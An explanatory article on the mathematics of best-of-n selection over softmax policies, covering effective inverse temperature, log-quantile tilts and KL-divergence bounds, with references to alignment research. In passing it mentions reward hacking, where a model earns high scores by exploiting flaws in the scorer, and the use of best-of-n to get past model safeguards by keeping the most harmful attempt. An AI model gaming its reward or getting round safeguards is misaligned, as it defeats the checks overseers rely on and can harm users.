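# Best-of-n selection over a softmax policy and its effective inverse temperature

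## What are a softmax policy, an inverse temperature and best-of-n selection?

Best-of-n selection means drawing n candidates from a random process, scoring each one, and keeping the one with the highest score. Developers of language models use it to choose among several answers to the same question. It is also a simple model of an agent that looks at a handful of options and takes the best.

A policy assigns a probability to every available action. A softmax policy gives more probability to actions with higher utility (a number for how much the chooser values the action), and it favours them more strongly as a parameter called the inverse temperature increases. Best-of-n selection, which draws n actions from the policy and keeps the best one, also favours high-utility actions more strongly than the original policy does. This raises the question of whether best-of-n selection is equivalent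 to a softmax policy with a different inverse temperature, and if so, which one.

### The softmax policy

Write U(a) for the utility of action a and β for the inverse temperature. A softmax policy picks a with probability

π(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(βU(b)) over all actions b. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists call the same formula the Boltzmann distribution, with low energy in the place of high utility, and the word "temperature" comes from there: T = 1/β. At β = 0, which is infinitely hot, utility makes no difference and every action is equally likely. As β grows, probability drains towards the action with the highest utility, and in the limit the policy always picks it.

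Users of language models meet the same parameter as the "temperature" setting. The model gives each token (a word or a piece of one) a score, and a softmax over those scores at temperature T gives the probability that each token comes next. Lee-Jenkins (2025), in *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction*, describes this step and notes two facts that hold for any softmax policy: adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and multiplying every score by a factor has the same effect as dividing the temperature by it. So β means little unless one knows the scale of the utilities. For example, an inverse temperature of 5 is high if utilities run from 0 to 10 and very low if they run from 0 to 0.01.

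What matters is β times a gap in utility. Take two actions, a and b, and let Δ = U(a) − U(b). In the ratio of their probabilities Z cancels:

π(a) / π(b) = exp(βU(a)) / exp(βU(b)) = exp(βΔ).

The logarithm of this ratio, the log-odds, is therefore βΔ. Other actions on the menu do not affect it. If a and b are the only two actions, then π(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

Suppose βΔ = 0.1. Then a is exp(0.1) ≈ 1.105 times as likely as b, so the policy chooses a 52.5% of the time and b 47.5%. An observer would need about 1,600 choices before the expected excess of a's over an even split reached two standard errors. At βΔ = 1 the split is 73.1% to 26.9%. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example with larger gaps, in which three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 and the inverse temperature is 1. The best outcome gets 99.3% of the probability,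 the second 0.7%, and the third almost nothing.

### Exponential tilts and KL divergence

To tilt a policy exponentially, multiply the probability of each action by exp(λU(a)) and renormalise. The number λ is the tilt strength. Applied to a softmax policy, the tilt takes one line:

exp(βU(a)) × exp(λU(a)) = exp((β + λ)U(a)).

Tilting a softmax policy at β by λ gives a softmax policy at β + λ. The log-odds between any two actions rise by λ times their gap. In the example above, a tilt with λΔ = 0.9 raises βΔ from 0.1 to 1 and the probability of the better action from 52.5% to 73.1%.

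A tilt works on any starting policy, softmax or not, and it turns up wherever someone wants a higher score without straying too far from where they began. The usual measure of straying is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a new policy q and an old policy p it is

KL(q‖p) = the sum over actions of q(a) × log(q(a) / p(a)).

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only if the two policies are identical, and swapping q and p generally changes its value. Moving from 52.5% to 73.1% in the two-action example gives a divergence of 0.09 nats, and moving from a fair coin to certainty gives log 2, or 0.69 nats. A post by OpenAI on the mathematics of optimising a score also covers drawing until a sample lands in a chosen subset, where the divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. Accepting only samples from the top tenth of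 a distribution therefore gives a divergence of 2.3 nats.

The tilted policy is the solution to an optimisation problem that includes the KL divergence. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, consider an agent that starts from a prior policy and has limited resources for deliberating. The agent maximises expected utility minus 1/α times the KL divergence from the prior. The optimal policy is the prior tilted by exp(αU). They call α the inverse temperature and interpret it as a degree of rationality. At α = 0 the agent keeps its prior, and as α goes to infinity it chooses the best option.

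The same problem appears in the training of language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of alignment methods, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as attempts to raise a reward while staying close to a reference model. The exact solution is again a tilt, here of the reference model by the reward. If the reference model is a softmax policy and the reward is that policy's own utility, exact optimisation under a KL penalty would only lower the temperature.

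### Best-of-n selection

The best-of-n procedure has three steps.

1. Draw n actions independently from a policy, the base policy.
2. Compute the score of each.
3. Return the action with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

With n = 1, best-of-n selection is the same as the base policy. With larger n, the base policy still needs no retraining, but each choice takes n draws and n scorings. The procedure is still a random rule for picking actions, so it is itself a policy. Beirami and colleagues proved that its KL divergence from the base policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats. The same action can appear more than once among the n draws, and an action that the base policy never produces cannot be selected, however good it is.

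Best-of-n is also called "reranking" or "rejection sampling", but it differs from the rejection sampling that Ortega and colleagues describe. Their agent draws one action at a time and accepts it with probability exp(α(U(a) − U\*)), where U\* is the highest available utility. If it rejects the action, it draws again. The accepted action follows the tilted policy exactly, so an agent can reach a lower temperature just by sampling and discarding, without access to the formula for its own policy. But this acceptance rule depends on how far each action's utility falls short of U\*, and the number of draws varies. Best-of-n fixes the number of draws and compares the candidates only with one another, so their result does not show whether it also produces a tilted policy.

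An early large-scale use of best-of-n selection was WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that searches the web and writes answers with references. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) drew 4, 16 or 64 answers to a question and kept the one ranked highest by a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. With the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, human judges preferred the best-of-64 answer to an ordinary answer from the same model 68% of the time. The figure was 58% for reinforcement learning against the same reward model, which, unlike best-of-n, changes the network's weights. Some of the difference may come from browsing, since 64 attempts can visit many more websites than one. The team set the sampling temperature separately, using human evaluation to tune it, and fixed it at 0.8.

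The method has since spread well beyond question answering. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) describes sampling many candidates and keeping one as "now a standard way" to make language models and agents more accurate, and studies it on mathematics, science questions, code and software-engineering agents. This is a form of test-time compute, which means using more computation when the model answers instead of when it trains. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 2 was fine-tuned on best-of-n outputs, and that other researchers have used the method to bypass models' safeguards by selecting the most harmful of n attempts.

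### Where the score comes from

So far the word "score" has covered two situations, which need separate treatment.

In one of them, the score is the utility that the softmax policy already uses, so the agent makes several noisy choices based on its preferences and then uses the same preferences to pick among them. Turner and Tadepalli include a case of this sort in their paper on why many kinds of agent might tend to seek power. They list "Boltzmann-rational" choice (a softmax policy) and best-of-k choice as separate decision rules over the same utilities, with the k options drawn uniformly from the menu. A uniform draw is a softmax policy at β = 0. Under both rules, if one set of outcomes is larger than another in a suitable sense, the rule favours the larger set for most ways of shuffling the utilities among the outcomes. Their argument relies on this property, which holds whether or not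 best-of-k is itself a softmax policy, but that question matters to anyone who wants to measure how decisive such an agent is with a single number.

In the other situation, which is the usual one for language models, the score comes from an external source: a reward model, a unit test that a program must pass, a second language model acting as judge, or a person. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, define best-of-n with a reward model and show that drawing more candidates can make the final answer worse when the reward model is imperfect. When the score is the utility one cares about, drawing more candidates cannot make the answer worse in expectation, because an extra candidate cannot lower the maximum.

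When the score comes from outside the policy, "lowering the temperature" also becomes ambiguous. Any policy that gives every action some probability is trivially a softmax policy, with the logarithm of each action's probability as its utility and β equal to 1. Lowering the temperature of that policy concentrates it on the answers the model was already most likely to give, while selecting by a reward model concentrates it on answers the reward model rates highly, which may be quite different. The fair comparison for best-of-n is therefore a tilt of the base policy by the outside score, with strength λ, and the base policy's own β plays no part in it.

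WebGPT's reward model illustrates how a softmax choice and a best-of-n choice treat the same score differently. Nakano and colleagues scaled its scores so that the difference between two answers is the log-odds that a human labeller prefers one to the other, which in effect models the labeller as a softmax chooser with β = 1. For a score gap of 0.1, the model predicts that labellers prefer the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time. Best-of-n selection between the same two answers always keeps the higher-scoring one, however small the gap.

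### Is selection a lower temperature?

The earlier policy with βΔ = 0.1 picks a, the better of two actions, 52.5% of the time in a single draw. If it instead draws four actions and keeps the best by its own utility, it ends up with the worse action only if all four draws produce it. That has probability 0.475⁴, or about 5.1%, so the policy now picks a about 95% of the time. To do the same in a single draw, a softmax policy would need βΔ ≈ 2.9, which for the same Δ means an inverse temperature 29 times as high. The effective inverse temperature, β_eff, is the inverse temperature at which a softmax policy matches the best-of-n result on some stated measure.

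With two actions such a match always exists, because there is only one probability to get right. With three or more, a single β has to fit several probabilities at once, and it may not be able to, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, while a tilt also depends on their size. If the top action's score rises from 1 to 100 and the base policy stays fixed, best-of-n behaves as before, but a tilt with the same β changes greatly.

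In October 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar, in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, studied which base policies and reward functions make the divergence between the best-of-n policy and the tilted policy exactly zero, a question earlier work had left open.

### A warning about notation

Papers on this topic use the letter β in two opposite ways. Beirami and colleagues use it for the weight of the KL penalty, so their tilted policy multiplies the base policy by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and a large β keeps the policy close to the base. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, multiply the base policy by exp(βr), so a large β moves the policy far from the base.

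Papers also use the word "temperature" inconsistently. *Soft Best-of-n* is a variant that draws n candidates and then picks among them with a softmax instead of always taking the top one. Ordinary best-of-n is the limit as the temperature goes to zero in the notation of *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), but the limit as the temperature goes to infinity in the notation of Aminian and colleagues.

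| Work | Factor in the policy | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Beirami and colleagues | exp(r/β) | their 1/β is λ |
| Aminian and colleagues | exp(βr) | their β is λ |
| Balasundaram and Rameshwar | exp(βr) | their β is λ |
| *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* | exp(r/λ) | its 1/λ is λ |
| Ortega and colleagues | exp(αU) | their α is λ |
| Turner and Tadepalli | exp(TU) | their T is β |
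| Lee-Jenkins | exp(s/T), with s the token score | 1/T is β |

From here on, β multiplies the utility in a softmax policy and λ multiplies the score in a tilt. Increasing β or λ shifts probability toward the options with the highest utility or score, respectively.

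## What distribution does best-of-n selection produce?

For a finite menu, a short formula gives the exact probability that best-of-n selection picks each action from the base policy's probabilities and the score's ranking of the actions.

### The exact formula

We number the actions from lowest score to highest, starting at 1, and assume for now that no two scores are equal. The base policy chooses action i with probability π(i). The quantile of action i, F_i, is the probability that one draw from the base policy scores no higher than action i, so F_i = π(1) + … + π(i). We set F_0 = 0, and F_i reaches 1 at the highest-scoring action.

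The winner of n draws ranks at or below action i only if all n draws do. The draws are independent, so this has probability F_i^n. By the same reasoning the winner ranks strictly below action i with probability F_{i−1}^n. Subtracting gives the probability that action i wins:

P_n(i) = F_i^n − F_{i−1}^n.

Beirami and colleagues prove this by laying the actions side by side on the line from 0 to 1, worst on the left, each in a block as wide as its base probability. Drawing from the base policy is then the same as dropping a point uniformly at random on the line and returning the action whose block it hits. Best-of-n drops n points and returns the action under the rightmost one. The rightmost point lies below t with probability t^n, which gives the formula.

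For a language model, the actions are whole answers to one prompt, and the quantiles are specific to that prompt. A mediocre answer to an easy question and an excellent answer to a hard one may have the same raw score but very different quantiles.

### A three-action example

Suppose a softmax policy with β = 1 chooses among three actions with utilities 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Best-of-four selection draws four actions from this policy and keeps the one with the highest utility.

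| Utility | Base probability | Quantile F | F⁴ | Best-of-4 probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| 1 | 0.2447 | 0.3348 | 0.01256 | 0.01249 |
| 2 | 0.6652 | 1 | 1 | 0.98744 |

Each entry in the last column is the F⁴ entry in its row minus the F⁴ entry above it. Best-of-4 selects the worst action only if all four draws produce it, which happens about once in 15,000 tries. It selects the top action 98.7% of the time, compared with about two-thirds of the time for a single draw.

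With so few actions, the draws often repeat. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) expands the difference F_i^n − F_{i−1}^n into a sum with one term for each number of times the winning action can appear. For the top action here, the terms are 10.0% for one appearance, 29.8% for two, 39.4% for three and 19.6% for four. The winning action is therefore drawn more than once in almost nine runs out of ten.

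The best-of-4 distribution is not exactly a softmax policy over these utilities at any inverse temperature. The gaps between neighbouring actions are both 1, so any softmax policy must give the same odds for 2 against 1 as for 1 against 0. The base policy gives 2.7 to 1 in each case, but best-of-4 gives 79 to 1 for the upper pair and 190 to 1 for the lower pair. Some inverse temperatures come close to the best-of-4 distribution, depending on the measure of closeness.

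### The continuous limit and the log-quantile tilt

The formula becomes simpler when there are very many actions and each is rare. The blocks on the line are then narrow, and across a narrow block the difference F_i^n − F_{i−1}^n is roughly n × F^(n−1) times the width of the block. In the limit, the density of the best-of-n policy is

π_n(a) = n × F(a)^(n−1) × π(a).

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses this form. For n = 4, selection multiplies the density of the best actions by 4, an action at the 90th percentile by 2.9, the median action by 0.5 and an action at the 10th percentile by 0.004. It raises the density of actions above roughly the 63rd percentile and lowers it for the rest.

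Since F^(n−1) = exp((n−1) log F), this is an exponential tilt of the base policy. The tilt's score is log F, the logarithm of the quantile, and its strength is exactly n − 1. The factor n in front renormalises the distribution. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) give the same derivation in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* and stress that the tilt acts on this rank score, not the raw score.

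Best-of-n is always a softmax reweighting of the base policy on the scale of log-quantiles, but usually not on the scale of utility. The two scales agree only if log F increases linearly with the score, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar identified the one family of continuous score distributions for which this holds.

The log-quantile scale runs from minus infinity for the worst actions to 0 for the best, so a ten-point gap in percentile covers much more of the scale near the bottom than near the top. Best-of-4 multiplies the odds of an action at the 100th percentile relative to one at the 90th by (1/0.9)³, or about 1.37. For an action at the 11th percentile relative to one at the 1st, it multiplies the odds by 11³, or 1,331. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, conclude from the shape of the logarithm that best-of-n does more to avoid bad outputs than to seek out very good ones.

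The winners of best-of-n selection crowd towards the top of the base distribution as n increases. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the winner's quantile u has density n × u^(n−1) for any base policy and any score, provided the scores are continuous. Its average is n/(n + 1), which is 0.8 for best-of-4. At n = 64, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of the base distribution. Within that top 1%, selection favours the very best action over one at the 99th percentile by a factor of only 1.9 relative to the base policy, so most of the crowding comes from filtering out lower-scoring actions.

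### Discrete actions and the collision correction

Real menus are finite, and the continuous formula can go badly wrong on them. For the top action in the three-action example it gives 4 × 1³ × 0.665 = 2.66, which is not a probability. Sessa and colleagues needed a version that works for discrete outputs, because their aim at Google DeepMind was to train a language model to produce in a single draw what best-of-n would have selected. Their formula is

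P_n(i) = π(i) × F_i^(n−1) × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)), where r = F_{i−1}/F_i.

To derive it, we can group the runs in which action i wins by the position k where i first appears. The k − 1 draws before it must all be strictly worse, and the n − k draws after it must be no better, which has probability F_{i−1}^(k−1) × π(i) × F_i^(n−k). Summing over k and factoring out F_i^(n−1) leaves the sum in brackets.

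The factor F_i^(n−1) is the tilt from the continuous case. The sum in brackets corrects for collisions, meaning draws that produce the same action more than once, and lies between 1 and n. For the worst action, r is 0 and the sum is 1, which is correct because that action is selected only when all n draws produce it. If an action is rare but ranks well, r is close to 1, the sum is close to n, and the continuous formula approximately holds. For example, with n = 16, the sum is 15.87 for an action with probability 0.001 at the 90th percentile.

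In the three-action example with n = 4, the sums are 1.48, 1.36 and 1, from best to worst. Leaving them out and renormalising gives probabilities of 98.63%, 1.36% and 0.010%, compared with the exact 98.74%, 1.25% and 0.007%. The pure log-quantile tilt is slightly inaccurate for discrete actions, but there are two ways to make it exact.

Sessa and colleagues include the correction in the score by adding log(sum)/(n − 1) to log F_i. Best-of-n then exactly solves the KL-penalised problem from the previous section, with this adjusted log-quantile as the reward and 1/(n − 1) as the weight on the KL penalty. However, the reward then depends on n.

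The other way is to go back to the points on the line. There the tilt needs no correction, because the winning point u has density n × u^(n−1), and the discrete probabilities come from adding up that density over each action's block:

∫ n × u^(n−1) du from F_{i−1} to F_i = F_i^n − F_{i−1}^n.

For language models, the correction seems to matter little in practice. Sessa and colleagues dropped it during training after observing that it had no significant effect. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned some models on the exact best-of-n objective and others on a simpler lower bound, which rewards the log-quantile with weight n − 1 and has no collision term. The two sets of models performed very similarly. Both results concern whole texts, where any particular output is rare. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch likewise defend the continuous approximation for prompts that have many possible responses and no dominant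 one. The exact formula is safer for a question with a single overwhelmingly likely answer, because that case is closer to the three-action menu.

### What happens with ties

Many scorers, such as unit tests that return only pass or fail, give tied scores. The formula still gives the right total probability for each group of tied actions, because the group occupies one block on the line. The tie-breaking rule determines how that total is split within the group.

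Amini and colleagues break ties with a fixed order, such as alphabetical order, which in effect makes all the scores distinct. The original formula then applies unchanged. Choi and colleagues work out the other common rule, which picks at random among the tied draws, counting duplicates separately. An action with a given score has its base probability multiplied by

(F^n − F₋^n) / (F − F₋),

where F₋ is the probability that one draw scores strictly lower. Every action in the tied group gets the same multiplier, so the actions keep the odds they had under the base policy. A softmax tilt does the same to actions with equal scores.

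Suppose a test in the three-action example passes the top action and fails the other two. Best-of-4 still picks the top action 98.74% of the time. The two failures share the remaining 1.26% in their original ratio of 2.7 to 1, so the worst action gets 0.34%. With distinct scores it got 0.007%, about a fiftieth as much. The pass/fail score doesn't distinguish between the two failures, so drawing more samples doesn't change their ratio. Similarly, if several actions tie for the highest score, the policy converges on the whole group as n grows, keeping their original ratios.

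Random tie-breaking can also be pictured as points on a line. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) breaks ties with an independent random number attached to each draw, which is equivalent to spreading the tied draws evenly across their block.

### Repeated selection and fractional n

Applying best-of-m to the outputs of best-of-n gives best-of-mn. For example, best-of-2 turns each quantile F into F², and a second round turns F² into F⁴, which is best-of-4. Sessa and colleagues use this in training by repeatedly teaching a model to imitate best-of-n of a recent version of itself, with n as small as 2, so that they never need to sample with a very large n directly.

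The strengths of softmax tilts by the same utility add, so two tilts of strength 1 make one of strength 2. But two rounds of best-of-2, each a log-quantile tilt of strength 1, make a tilt of strength 3, because the second round uses the quantiles of the already improved policy, whose log F is twice the original policy's.

The formula F_i^n − F_{i−1}^n gives valid probabilities for any real n of at least 1, not just whole numbers. For continuous scores, Choi and colleagues note that a log-quantile tilt of any strength λ is the best-of-(λ + 1) distribution. At n = 1.5, the top action in the three-action example has probability 0.806, between 0.665 for a single draw and 0.888 for best-of-2. Beirami and colleagues use fractional n to trace the whole path of best-of-n policies for a model whose three outcomes, from least to most preferred, have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. They compare this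 path with the path of solutions to a KL-penalised problem and find that the two can pass through very different distributions.

They also remark that it may not be immediately clear how to sample from the fractional version. Randomising the number of draws does not produce that distribution. *Best-of-Poisson*, a method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), draws one sample plus a Poisson number of extras with mean μ, so the strength of selection can vary smoothly. But the winner's quantile has density (1 + μu) × exp(−μ(1 − u)), which differs from the fractional version's density. With μ = 3, the method uses four draws on average but makes only one draw 5% of the time, so it selects bad actions more often than best-of-4 does.

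Someone who knows the quantiles can sample the fractional version with the rejection procedure of Ortega and colleagues, accepting each draw with probability F^(n−1). For continuous scores, the accepted action follows the best-of-n distribution exactly, and the average number of draws is n, the same as for ordinary best-of-n. However, estimating F usually takes many draws, whereas ordinary best-of-n doesn't require calculating quantiles.

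### Only the ranking matters

The scores enter the formula only through the quantiles F_i, which depend only on the order of the scores. Replacing every score by its square root, its exponential or any other increasing function therefore does not change the F_i or the best-of-n distribution, though it generally changes a softmax tilt.

Throughout the table, the base policy's probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and only the middle action's score changes. Each cell lists the probabilities from the best action to the worst.

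| Scores | Tilt of strength 3 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 98.17%, 1.80%, 0.03% | 98.74%, 1.25%, 0.007% |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 78.56%, 21.41%, 0.03% | 98.74%, 1.25%, 0.007% |
| 2, 0.1, 0 | 99.84%, 0.12%, 0.03% | 98.74%, 1.25%, 0.007% |

When the score is the same utility that defines the softmax policy, doubling all the utilities while β stays at 1 sharpens the base policy. Best-of-4 then gives a different result, even though the selection step is the same.

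Whether a method should ignore the size of the scores depends on what the scores mean. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch point out that a reward known only through people's choices between pairs of answers is determined only up to an increasing transformation, so a method that responds to the size of the gaps between scores depends on something the data do not determine. Amini and colleagues expect an objective based on ranks to be less sensitive to outliers and to the scale of the rewards. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that it is also more robust to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scorer.

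Best-of-n ignores the size of the score differences, which loses information if the scores measure something real, such as money or lives. The tilt in the table often picks the second-best action when it scores 0.1 below the best, but hardly ever when it scores 1.9 below. Best-of-4 misses the top action 1.26% of the time in both cases.

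## How far does best-of-n move the policy from where it started?

For continuous scores, the KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from its base policy is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, regardless of the base policy or the score. On a finite menu the divergence is smaller, sometimes much smaller, but for several years papers used the formula as if it were exact.

### The formula for continuous scores

Selection multiplies the density of an action at quantile u by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning actions:

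KL = log n + (n − 1) × E[log u].

The winner's quantile u therefore follows what statisticians call the Beta(n, 1) distribution. To find the average of log u, take the negative logarithm of each draw's quantile. For a single draw this behaves like a random waiting time, exponentially distributed with mean 1. The winner has the highest quantile, so it has the shortest of n such waits, and the shortest of n independent exponential waits has mean 1/n. So E[log u] = −1/n, and

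KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Best-of-n (nats) | Accepting only the top 1/n (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.16 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 11.00 |

The last column is log n, the divergence of a policy that accepts only samples from the top 1/n of the distribution. The divergence of best-of-n is up to one nat lower because its selected sample is often outside the top 1/n. This happens 32% of the time with n = 4 and about 37% of the time for large n.

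Once n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.69 nats, so moving the policy far from where it started takes a very large number of samples. In its 2022 post, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach the same distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran best-of-n at that size in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to test a curve they had fitted on values of n up to 1,000.

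### An upper bound used as an equality

The formula appears in a footnote to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which compared best-of-n with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. At equal average reward, human labellers rated the two kinds of policy similar in quality, but the PPO policy had a higher KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues used the same formula to calculate KL for best-of-n, as did *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

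OpenAI's post gave the formula on the condition that the distribution has no point masses (single outputs with positive probability). A language model with a limit on output length has finitely many outputs, so every output it can produce is a point mass. In a 2025 ICML paper, Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound when the set of outputs is finite.

Their counterexample is a fair coin. The base policy picks outcome 0 or outcome 1 with probability 1/2 each, and outcome 1 has the higher score. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 1/2^n. The KL divergence is therefore

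log 2 − h(1/2^n),

where h(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x) is the entropy of a coin that lands on one side with probability x. Entropy is never negative, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats.

| n | True KL for the fair coin | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 1.403 |
| 64 | 0.693 | 3.174 |

The formula keeps growing with n even though the policy has almost nowhere left to go after ten draws.

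Beirami and colleagues point out that, because of this error, published curves of reward or win rate against KL overstated how far best-of-n had moved the policy, so the real trade-off is at least as good as the reported one. The finding that reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n for the same reward therefore still holds. Gao and colleagues advised against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between different methods, because a change to the policy unrelated to the reward still adds to the KL divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot for very little KL.

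### Why finite menus fall short

The picture of actions as blocks on a line explains the missing divergence. The position of the rightmost of n uniform points has a KL divergence of exactly log n − (n − 1)/n from the position of a single uniform point. But the chosen action shows only which block the rightmost point hit, and by the data processing inequality, discarding its position within the block can't increase the KL divergence.

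*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this inequality and the exponential waiting times above to give a second proof that also covers tied scores and infinite sets of outputs. Mroueh also gave conditions for equality: no two outputs have the same score, and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

The proof by Beirami and colleagues gives the exact size of the shortfall as a sum over actions. Each action's term is the probability that it wins times the KL divergence of the winning point's position within that action's block from a uniform position in the same block. Narrow blocks contribute almost nothing, because u^(n−1) hardly changes across them. A wide block at the top of the line contributes a lot, because the winning point usually lands there and tends to fall near its right-hand edge.

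The three-action softmax policy from the previous section, with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, has such a block. Under best-of-4 its true KL divergence is 0.352 nats, while the formula gives 0.636. The top action's block accounts for 98% of the difference.

### The ceiling

Selection multiplies each action's probability by the average of n × u^(n−1) over its block. This factor is largest for the top action. If the top action has base probability p, its factor is

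(1 − (1 − p)^n) / p,

which is always less than 1/p. The KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of these factors, so it cannot exceed −log p. As n grows, the policy almost always returns the top action and the divergence approaches this ceiling.

In the three-action example, the ceiling is −log 0.665, or 0.408 nats. Best-of-4 already reaches 0.352 nats, so more draws can add at most 0.056. The formula exceeds the ceiling for all n ≥ 3.

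When best-of-n ranks draws by the same utility that defines the softmax policy, the top-ranked action is also the most probable one. The ceiling on the KL divergence from the base policy is then at most the logarithm of the number of actions, and it falls as β rises. For utilities 2, 1 and 0, the ceiling is 1.10 nats at β = 0, 0.41 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 3. At β = 3 the base policy already picks the top action 95% of the time, so best-of-n can hardly change it.

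If an outside score favours an action that the base policy rarely produces, the divergence has a high ceiling but takes many draws to approach it. Beirami and colleagues give an example with five outputs, in which the best has probability 0.0001 and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence levels off near 1.4 nats once the second-best output wins almost every time, and rises again only when n is large enough for the draws to have a reasonable chance of including the best one. It is 1.41 nats at n = 100, 1.82 at n = 1,000 and 5.67 at n = 10,000, and its ceiling is 9.21. The formula gives 3.62, 5.91 and 8.21 for the same values of n.

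Ties for the highest score lower the ceiling on the KL divergence from the base policy. If the rule breaks these ties at random, the ceiling is minus the logarithm of the tied actions' combined base probability. For example, if a fifth of a model's programs pass a unit test, selecting by that test moves the model at most log 5, or 1.61 nats, even if the model never writes the same program twice. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n exceeds this ceiling at n = 64, where it gives 3.17 nats.

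The KL divergence of a softmax tilt has the same upper bound. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, proved that soft best-of-n, which picks among the n candidates with a softmax, never moves further from the base policy than the full exponential tilt it approximates. As the tilt strength goes to infinity, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n, and the tilt puts all its probability on the top action, with a divergence of −log p. The tilt's divergence rises continuously from zero to this value, so some tilt strength always matches best-of-n in KL.

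### When the formula is accurate

Many language-model outputs are so improbable that the formula is nearly exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that if no output has probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is therefore accurate when n²δ is much less than 1. With n = 64 and a δ of one in a million, the error is at most about 0.008 nats.

This condition follows from a slightly sharper bound that uses the sum of the squared output probabilities in place of δ. That sum is the probability that two draws are the same, and the bound equals four times the expected number of matching pairs among the n draws. So the formula is safe to use if a batch of n samples is very unlikely to contain a repeat.

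The condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. With 1,000 equally likely outputs and n = 100, n²δ is 10 and the bound allows an error of 19.8 nats, but the actual error is about 0.0004. Repeats are common in such a batch, but u^(n−1) still changes little across each block. In numerical tests on uniform menus of 10 to 10,000 outputs, Beirami and colleagues found that the divergence follows the formula while n is well below the number of outputs and levels off when the two are about equal. A better rule of thumb is to multiply n by the base probability of the winning output. The formula is accurate if the product is far below 1 and can be badly wrong if it is far above 1.

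Short factual questions fail this test. Beirami and colleagues sampled answers from Gemma 9B, an open-weight Google model, and ranked them by the model's own log-probability, so the best answer was also the most likely one. For prompts such as asking for the capital of France, the formula's value was already far too high at n of about 20. They saw similar behaviour when ranking answers by brevity. The same n can therefore move a model by several nats on an open-ended prompt and by almost nothing on an easy question. Averaging over prompts hides this variation, although the upper bound still holds for the average.

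### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact KL divergence requires the quantile of every output, which nobody can calculate for a language model. Beirami and colleagues proposed an estimator that needs only the base probability ε of one output:

d_n(ε) = (1 − ε)^n × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)^n) × log[(1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε].

The second term is the exact contribution of a top action with probability ε, and the first term treats the distribution below that action as continuous. If ε is the top action's base probability, d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the divergence, and it is often tight. In the three-action example, it gives 0.357 nats, and the true value is 0.352.

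In practice the top output is unknown, so the estimator uses the base probability of whichever output won, averaged over repeated runs of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues proved that the result never exceeds log n − (n − 1)/n. They conjecture that on average it never falls below the true divergence, and this held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests. In the three-action example the average is 0.360.

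A single run can give a misleading estimate when a rare output scores best. In the five-output example at n = 1,000, the estimator returns 5.91 nats if the rare output is selected and 1.39 if it is not, while the true divergence is 1.82. Averaging over runs fixes this only if there are enough runs for the rare output to appear.

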